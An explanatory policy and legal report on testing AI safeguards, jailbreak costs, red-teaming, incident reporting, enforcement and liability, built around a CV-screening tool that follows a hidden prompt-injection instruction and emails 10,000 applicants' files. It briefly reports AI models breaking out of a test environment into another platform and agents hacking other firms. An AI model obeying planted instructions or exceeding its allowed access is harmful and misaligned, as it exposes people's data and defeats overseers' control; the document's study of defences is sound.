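Testers often report how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, that both had safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons. An expert used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A novice would presumably need far longer.

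That is progress, but it is uneven. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and even a well-defended model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models remained especially hard to protect. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The screening company therefore can't assume that renting a more capable model will make its tool harder to fool.

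Testers can also measure an attacker's effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same toolkit against four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost for those models at more than $14,000.

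AISI had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. The two results are compatible because they involve different attackers. AISI's experts could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, while FAR.AI's main figures are for a low-effort attacker using a ready-made toolkit. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor and says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. But a salesperson could truthfully quote FAR.AI's $14,000 figure without mentioning that AISI broke the safeguards within hours, so results need to be reported with the attacker's access and skill.

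### Who should do the attacking

The results of a safeguard test depend partly on whether the developer uses its own staff, offers prizes, invites outside evaluators or has software generate the attacks.

| Testers | Main cost | Independence | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Salaries | Low | Weaknesses that follow from assumptions they share with the designers |
| Paid competition | Prizes, and staff to check entries | Moderate, since the company writes the rules | Attacks that take more work than the prize is worth |
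| Outside evaluators | Fees or public money, and staff time to arrange access | High, if the developer neither picks nor pays them | Whatever they lack the time or access to try |
| Automated testing | Computing | Depends on who runs it | Attacks its search was not built to find |

Internal teams know the system best and can start testing before it is finished. But they work for the firm that wants to launch it, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on them alone. Competitions bring in people with unusual ideas, and Anthropic's paid red-teaming of its classifiers found weaknesses that led to a redesign. However, someone who finds a very good attack may keep it or sell it elsewhere.

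Automated testing can require little labor or hardware. In Franco (2026), *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, an attacking model wrote the attempts while the software scored the replies and kept a log. Franco later added Fable 5.1 to the study, which is easier when nobody has to reassemble a team. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their eight full adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so a small software company has little excuse for testing only with fixed prompts.

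At the other extreme, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of computing on one data-centre chip to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after repairs. AISI's human testers still found other attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison on a selected group of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025, but the GPT-5.6 results suggest that it is still worth paying human testers.

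Outside evaluators depend heavily on the access the developer gives them. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and the ability to switch off individual safeguards. This let testers examine each safeguard separately and look for an attack that could get past all of them. OpenAI also hired four private organisations to attack GPT-5.6 over more than a month. It prefers firms it has worked with before because they already know its systems. This makes them efficient, but a firm that wants another contract may be less willing to report findings that embarrass its client.

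The screening company can't afford most of this. It could reasonably run an automated attacker on every new version and hire an outside tester, chosen by the agency or a trade body, for a week each year. The laboratory's tests don't replace either of these, because they don't cover the company's converter or email function.

### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Outside researchers find many weaknesses without being asked to look, and they take a legal risk in doing so. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher may lose an account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. Laws against computer misuse, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, were written to address break-ins. It's often unclear whether they cover someone who only types a clever prompt into a public service.

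In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting weaknesses (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour matters because automated enforcement can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities would decide who qualifies, or suspended researchers would get a proper appeal.

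The protection can depend on conduct, so that criminals can't get it just by claiming to be researchers after being caught. A person who reports the weakness promptly, takes no more data than is needed to show the problem and doesn't demand money is behaving differently from a thief. A company's promise also doesn't prevent the police from investigating.

Existing protection for researchers is patchy. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into AI bias and similar faults. It thought researchers were hindered mainly by companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law couldn't fix. In the EU, firms that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree, under certain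 conditions, not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to, but this offers less protection to researchers they haven't invited.

Research on a hiring tool is harder to protect than research on a chatbot because it involves more parties. Suppose a researcher sends the agency an invented CV with hidden text. The screening company may have promised not to sue, but the agency and the laboratory haven't. If the attack works, the invented applicant may take an interview slot from a real one. The company could avoid most of these problems by offering researchers a copy of the tool with made-up applicants. For companies that won't, legal protection in statute would be more dependable than a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw once a finding embarrasses it.

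### Choosing a pass mark

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to compare across versions when deciding whether a tool has passed, but it is also easy to manipulate. A developer can lower it by choosing weak attacks or allowing one attempt where a real attacker would make fifty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is a good sign of progress, but an outsider can't judge from 91.5% alone how difficult the tests were.

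A developer can also lower the attack success rate by blocking more honest users. Anthropic openly did this with Fable 5, setting its classifiers to block some harmless requests so that it could be more certain of blocking harmful ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages and cut the success of their fixed attacks to zero, but the detector then raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. A pass mark therefore has to limit false alarms too, and so should a duty to detect.

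An average can also hide the worst cases. If the agency's tool stopped all 48 of a month's attempts to gain first place but neither of the two attempts to steal files, its attack success rate would be only 4%.

The time or money testers need to break the safeguards once is closer to what an attacker cares about. But a developer can lengthen the time by hiring inexperienced testers, telling them little or limiting how many prompts they can send per hour. Luck also plays a large part, because the figure depends on a single event. And it applies only to the first attacker. If that person posts the method on a forum, others can copy it in a few minutes.

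The severity of the worst break is the measure that best fits the purpose of the AI Act, since the Act is concerned with harm to people. A developer might manipulate this measure by ending the test before anyone finds something serious, disconnecting the email function during testing and citing safety as the reason, or describing a leak of 10,000 files as a minor issue. Clear definitions and a minimum testing time would prevent most of this.

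For the agency's tool, it makes sense to start with the most severe harm and fail any version that gives a tester even one applicant's file. If the tool can't send email outside the agency, an inspector can largely confirm this by reading the code and the permissions, without relying on 3,000 failed attacks. For attempts to gain first place, the pass mark could be a success rate of perhaps 2% over a stated number of attempts, with no more than 1% of honest CVs flagged. The number of hours before the first successful attack would then show whether the testers had tried hard enough for the other figures to be reliable. The agency or a regulator should set these numbers before the test, because a company that has already seen its results will be tempted to choose a pass mark that they just meet.

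## Reporting, repair and enforcement by regulators

Testing makes attacks less likely to succeed, but a developer also needs a plan for when one does. Suppose the screening company let its tool send email outside the recruitment agency. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, a recruiter finds that the tool has followed a hidden instruction and sent 10,000 applicants' files to a stranger.

### The first days after an attack

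The company first has to stop the leak by withdrawing the tool's permissions to use email and the shared folder. It should leave the tool itself unedited for now, because an edited tool may no longer behave as it did during the attack. For high-risk systems, *Article 73* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

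The company then preserves the evidence: the doctored CV, the email, the logs, a record of what the approval screen showed, and the exact versions of the converter, the instructions and the model. The laboratory may replace the rented model within weeks, so the company should ask it on the first day to save its own logs and keep that version available.

Data protection law sets the most urgent deadline. The agency decides what happens to applicants' data, so under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, which means by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must also tell the applicants if the leak puts them at high risk, which seems likely when a thief has their employment histories. If the company had noticed first, it would have had to tell the agency without undue delay.

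After the repair, the company has to retest many times. If the hidden instruction works 2% of the time, an unrepaired tool would pass all ten of ten retests 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The attack would have to fail 149 times in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

Finally, the company tells its other customers, whose tools have the same weakness. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes this duty in Article 20, under which a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. Neither article applies to hiring tools yet, but the company's other customers would remain exposed if it waited until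 then to tell them.

### Which deadlines apply in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably not for hiring tools |
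| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |

Article 73's incident-reporting duty probably doesn't cover hiring tools until 2 December 2027. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the test for which systems are high-risk is in Chapter III and doesn't apply to hiring tools until the December date. The law firm Cooley leaves incident reporting out of its list of duties that kept their August date, which fits this reading but doesn't settle it.

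A "serious incident" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The agency's leak is probably the last of these, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission was still consulting on draft guidance in November 2025, three months after the Act's deadline for the final version. According to Hunton, another law firm, the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, though they would be "serious" only if they led to one of the listed harms.

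For the largest models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives more precise deadlines than "without undue delay". Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

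### Attacks that nobody has to report

Most of these rules probably don't cover the 48 monthly attempts to gain first place, even the successful ones. When an attempt succeeds, one applicant loses an interview, but no files leak, nobody is injured, and it isn't clear that anyone has breached a fundamental-rights obligation.

The Cyber Resilience Act might apply if the agency installs the tool as software instead of using it through a website. Good evidence that an applicant has exploited a flaw in the PDF converter could then trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. It's unclear whether prompt injection, which affects every language model to some degree, counts as a vulnerability in each product that uses one.

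Several other attacks can go unreported under every rule in the table. A user might jailbreak a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions that nobody can link to any harm, or an applicant might extract the scoring rules from a website. A developer might find a backdoor in its training data before anyone triggers it. Even when weights are stolen, California's law requires a report only if the theft leads to death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

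This leaves regulators knowing little about near misses. A hidden instruction that would have leaked 10,000 files if the mail server hadn't been down is as informative as one that succeeded. Regulators would probably learn more from a confidential channel for reporting such cases, like the ones airlines use, than from another deadline for reporting disasters.

Regulators may also hear about serious cases late. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

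Outsiders who find a weakness before criminals do usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the developer privately and agree on a date, often about 90 days away, after which they may publish. This gives the developer time to fix the weakness and a reason not to ignore it. Coordinated disclosure is harder with AI, because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models and a fix may only make the jailbreak less reliable. The finder may have to contact five laboratories, any of which could publish early. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and a contact address, both of which the screening company could set up in an afternoon.

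The Commission has opened its own reporting channels. According to 高, members of the public can complain about systems that the AI Office supervises, whistleblowers can report confidentially, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider. The screening company could use the last channel if its laboratory refused to share the information it needs to comply.

### Records that let an outsider judge

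An investigator who arrives in December can't see how careful the company was in March. The company should therefore keep four kinds of record, each with a date and the name of the person responsible:

- the threat model, including estimates that turned out wrong, such as two attempts a month to steal files
- test results, with the failures, the number of attempts and the version tested
- measures the company rejected, and why
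- changes after each incident, and the results of the retest.

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the technical documents that a provider of a high-risk system must have, including signed and dated test reports and descriptions of cybersecurity measures and changes during the system's life. It also requires an account of trade-offs between technical solutions, but doesn't explicitly mention defences the provider rejected. Records of those decisions may be the most revealing. For example, a provider might say it kept outside email because customers like personal replies. A much stronger reason would be that it removed outside email in April and two customers had to restore it to handle urgent cancellations.

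Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but they often have to keep the logs for only six months. If an employee plants false entries in the hiring archive in January and the company notices in September, the January logs may already have been lawfully deleted. The company should keep the history of changes to the archive for as long as it trains on the archive.

Lawyers sometimes advise companies to write less down, because an opponent can use a candid memo as evidence against them. The AI Act partly counters this. When authorities set a fine, they must consider, as appropriate, the measures the company had in place, whether it was negligent, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. A company without records has little evidence to offer on any of these points. But the Act encourages companies to keep candid records only if authorities treat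 candid companies more leniently, and they have had little chance so far to show that they do.

### Who checks in the EU

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the provider does this itself by checking its quality management, examining its technical documents and confirming that its development process matches them. Some other systems, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor called a notified body. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests of its own, and as a last resort it can demand the trained model.

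A repair may require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance and wasn't foreseen in the first assessment. The company can reduce the chance of this by describing likely security updates in its original documents. Otherwise it might hesitate to replace a faulty converter because of the paperwork.

National market surveillance authorities take over once a system is on sale. They can demand its documents and its training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. If a risky system breaks the rules, the authority can give the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can then restrict or ban it. An authority that can't get information about the rented model can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant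 within 30 days.

Much depends on whether these authorities are ready. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for their providers through the Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model through its programming interface or source code, and require safeguards, restricted access or a recall. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office also has exclusive authority over most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. If the laboratory sold its own screening tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, while a national authority would supervise the screening company's almost identical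 product.

The Office has started work with few people. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and puts the number of recipients above 30.

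In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The allegation is that the companies failed to contain their own agents, so even a fine wouldn't establish how well a model must resist attacks by outsiders.

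### The fines

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Selling a banned system, such as an image generator without adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking a high-risk provider's duties, including resilience to attacks | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving national authorities or notified bodies false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
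| Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, including reporting | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Breaking SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two EU figures. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower figure for high-risk systems and banned practices. If the screening company has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine for weak resilience would be €120,000. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

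Regulators can't impose some of these fines yet. Fines for high-risk systems will become available only when the duties start. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty already applies, but its article on penalties doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, so compliance depends mostly on goodwill for the first 15 months. Selling a badly protected image generator can already lead to a fine.

### Consumer protection in the United States

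The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI statute, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Weak security can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. False claims about security are deceptive.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat a hotel group's poor cybersecurity as an unfair business practice. Hackers had broken in three times, and the FTC blamed the breaches for at least $10.6 million in fraud. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to make its security "reasonable", because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to make a chatbot "reasonably resistant to jailbreaks" could fail for the same reason, while an order requiring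 the screening company to remove hidden text from CVs would be much less likely to fail because it specifies what the company must do.

The closest case to adversarial attacks involved IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software that had claimed a photo or video couldn't fool its system. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision paid nothing but agreed to an order not to make such claims without proper testing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

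The FTC seems less willing to hold companies responsible for what users do with their tools. In December 2025, it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. The screening company is therefore more likely to face FTC action for claiming in a brochure that its scoring is "injection-proof" than for the injections themselves.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and some of them can collect penalties for a first offence. In 2020, Dunkin' Brands paid New York $650,000 to settle claims that it had failed to respond properly when attackers tried stolen passwords on customers' accounts. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised an error rate for its hospital AI tool that the state considered misleadingly low. The settlement required clearer disclosures but no payment. California's attorney general can also sue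 a frontier developer under SB 53 for breaking its own published safety framework.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined an AI developer because its system was too easy to attack. The IntelliVision order concerned an unsupported claim, and the Dunkin' settlement concerned ordinary passwords. The lack of fines isn't good evidence that developers' defences are adequate, because most of the rules that would allow such a fine are new or haven't taken effect.

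### Did you test, or did it hold?

A process rule requires a developer to take certain steps, such as testing the tool and recording the results. Under an outcome rule, compliance depends on whether the defence worked.

Process rules suit a field in which no known defence stops every attack. A regulator can enforce them before anyone is harmed, and a developer can know in advance whether it has complied. The usual complaint is that they reward paperwork, such as a well-presented report on 300 easy attacks.

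Outcome rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but they can punish a company for bad luck, such as being attacked more often. A tool that obeys 2% of hidden instructions and receives 24 attempts a year to steal files has about a 38% chance of at least one leak. A careless rival's tool might obey 10% but receive only two attempts a year, giving it a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²). If every leak led to a fine, the more careful company would be about twice as likely to be fined in a given year.

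If a regulator or outside tester supplied the attacks, both companies would face the same ones, and the careless rival would fail five times as often. The regulator could then investigate a real leak and fine the developer only if its records showed poor precautions. Strict liability for leaks is easier to justify where the developer could easily have removed the danger, as the screening company could by turning off outside email.

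### Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories

In the United States, the debate is now about who should do the checking. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require outside testing of frontier models, place evaluators inside the laboratories and allow the government to block risky training.

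Evaluators inside a laboratory could see attacks that succeed on unreleased models, check whether a repair reached customers, and notice if staff dropped an embarrassing test. An outside tester with two weeks' access would miss much of this.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that costly rules written with the help of large laboratories would keep smaller competitors out. A size threshold would partly address this, because it could exempt companies like the screening firm, which pose no catastrophic risk. Safety advocates, by contrast, called a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress too weak. The draft wouldn't even have required evaluators to have a licence.

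Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to see things its way. Regulators who station examiners in large banks face the same problem. Rotating evaluators between companies and having the government pay them would help. They would also need the right to report a failed test to the regulator without the company's permission.

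## Compensation claims after a successful attack

A fine goes to the state, so the 10,000 applicants whose files the screening tool sent to a stranger have to sue to get compensation. Each applicant must show a kind of harm that the law compensates, identify a legally responsible defendant, and prove how the defendant is connected to the harm. The defendant will probably answer that a criminal caused it.

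### A leaked file and a lost interview

Attacks on the recruitment agency's tool mostly cause two kinds of harm. Applicants lose control of their personal data when their files leak, or lose the chance of a job when a doctored CV pushes them out of the top 500. The table gives rough answers on compensation for both. It also covers a case in which a self-driving car hits and injures a cyclist after a vandal tapes over part of a stop sign.

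| Basis of the claim | Injured cyclist | Leaked file | Lost interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Yes | Only if the leak causes a medically recognised illness | No |
| GDPR | No | Yes, unless the defendant proves it wasn't responsible | Probably not |
| US negligence | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The recitals in the pre-publication text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), distinguish leaked data from destroyed data. Privacy infringements,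 discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability "by themselves". An applicant who developed an anxiety disorder after the leak might still have a claim, but would have to prove that the leak caused the disorder.

The same limit affects AI agents that handle money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

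Most of the 10,000 applicants would do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hack that exposed millions of people's data at Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. In a November 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the loss of control over data as damage in itself and suggested that about €100 per person might be appropriate. At that rate, the 10,000 applicants could claim about €1 million in total.

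The applicant who lost an interview has suffered pure economic loss, a financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate this. French law can, and it also recognises a lost chance as damage. If one interviewee in ten gets a job, and the job is worth €20,000 more than the applicant's next-best option, the lost interview is worth about €2,000.

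Even in France, the applicant would have to prove that they would have got an interview without the attack. If 14 doctored CVs reach the top 500 undeservedly, the victims are the 14 honest applicants just below the cut-off. Only the agency has the ranking, and it may not know which CVs were doctored. A claim that the agency processed inaccurate data would probably fail too, because the victim's own score was accurate and only the doctored CVs were scored wrongly.

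US courts also tend to dismiss negligence claims for pure economic loss, though Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that data breaches have become an exception. One reason courts give for generally barring these claims is that parties can divide financial risks by contract. That reason applies poorly to the displaced applicant, who has no contract with the screening company and no chance to negotiate one.

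Discrimination law may help some displaced applicants. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to sue the software firm Workday on the theory that its screening tools made it an agent of employers. But displaced applicants would need evidence that the tool disadvantaged a protected group, such as people over 40, and they wouldn't get that evidence from an attack that displaced people at random.

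### Who is liable under the EU rules

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers. The injured cyclist can sue the carmaker. If a defective vision model made the car defective, the cyclist can also sue the firm that supplied the model, and can recover the full amount from either. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the car's design or the carmaker's instructions.

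If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the cyclist can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A firm that substantially modifies a product without the maker's involvement and puts it back on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. So a garage that installed its own driving software could be liable as if it were the carmaker.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. It's less clear how courts will treat a file of downloaded model weights, because the recitals exclude "information" and "mere source code" from the definition of a product.

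For the leaked CVs, the agency is the obvious defendant under the GDPR because it controls the data. The screening company is liable only if it broke its own duties as a processor, such as keeping data secure, or ignored the agency's instructions. If both were responsible, an applicant can claim the full amount from either.

### What the claimant has to prove

The cyclist must prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a security weakness can make a product defective.

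The collision alone doesn't prove a defect. A court might decide that the public is entitled to expect a car to cope with a taped stop sign, which is a well-known attack, but not with a sign disguised well enough to fool a human driver too. The carmaker can't avoid liability by warning in the manual that strangers may alter road signs, because under the recitals a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

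Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't if the product is defective because it lacks a software update that was needed for safety and was within their control. Suppose the carmaker learns of the tape trick in March, fixes new cars in April and leaves the old ones unrepaired. If an old car hits the cyclist in June, the carmaker can't escape liability by arguing that nobody knew of the trick when it sold the car. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that doesn't may have to compensate people for the resulting harm.

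Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer still controlled the product. This might protect a developer from liability for a completely new kind of attack. Researchers have described prompt injection for years, so the defence wouldn't cover it, even though nobody can fully repair the weakness. The developer would have to argue instead that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance.

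Injured people rarely have the evidence to prove any of this, so the directive helps them in several ways. If the cyclist presents a plausible case, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence, including its attack tests. The court presumes a defect if:

- the carmaker fails to disclose that evidence
- the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

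A carmaker that never tested its cars against altered road signs has no test results to disclose. But under the recitals, a product without legally required logs breaks a safety rule, so a manufacturer can't benefit from failing to record what its product did.

If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complicated, the cyclist only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the accident, is likely. The cyclist doesn't have to explain how the vision model works. The carmaker can try to rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the car stopped correctly in 10,000 tests with taped signs.

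These rules make a developer's records more useful in its defence, but also more likely to be used against it. The law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that disclosure may extend to messages from in-house lawyers, which many EU countries don't protect as confidential.

### Why the vandal doesn't get the carmaker off

Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's role in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals specifically mention a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the cyclist's losses come to €50,000, the carmaker owes €50,000 even if the judge thinks the vandal deserves most of the blame. The carmaker can try to recover money from the vandal, but bears the loss if nobody finds them.

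This rule applies only once the cyclist has proved a defect. If the vandal fooled a car that met every reasonable expectation, the carmaker owes nothing. The injured person's own carelessness can also reduce the payment. An injured car owner who had ignored a security update for six months, for example, might receive less than the cyclist.

The GDPR works in a similar way. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that a successful hack doesn't prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation holding the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability just because criminals broke in. The agency would therefore have to show that it was appropriate to let a model that reads strangers' CVs email 10,000 files.

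### When the EU rules start

The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products, including the screening tool that leaked files on 7 December. A substantial update can bring an old product under the new rules, so there may be disputes about web-based tools that their makers change every week.

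EU countries have to write the rules into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished in August. Another twelve had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since adopted its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists Austria and Bulgaria as still drafting, and the Bulgarian draft hadn't reached parliament by 27 November.

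If a country misses the deadline, the cyclist generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the cyclist may be able to sue the government for the delay. National laws may also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed easing the burden of proof at a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

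A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help people whose claims depend on a developer's fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It wasn't limited to physical injury, so it might have helped the displaced applicant in countries that compensate a lost chance.

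Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation, and its duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

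Supporters of a new law also want it to cover testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who is responsible when a system causes harm before its commercial launch. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap here because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service.

### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

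US negligence law varies between states, but a claimant normally has to establish four things:

- duty: the developer owed the claimant reasonable care
- breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have
- cause: the harm would not have happened otherwise, and was foreseeable
- harm: the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises.

The standard of care is the level of precaution a court expects. Choi explains that a developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but doesn't have to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. For the screening company, the result is probably much the same as under the AI Act's "state of the art" requirement.

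Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

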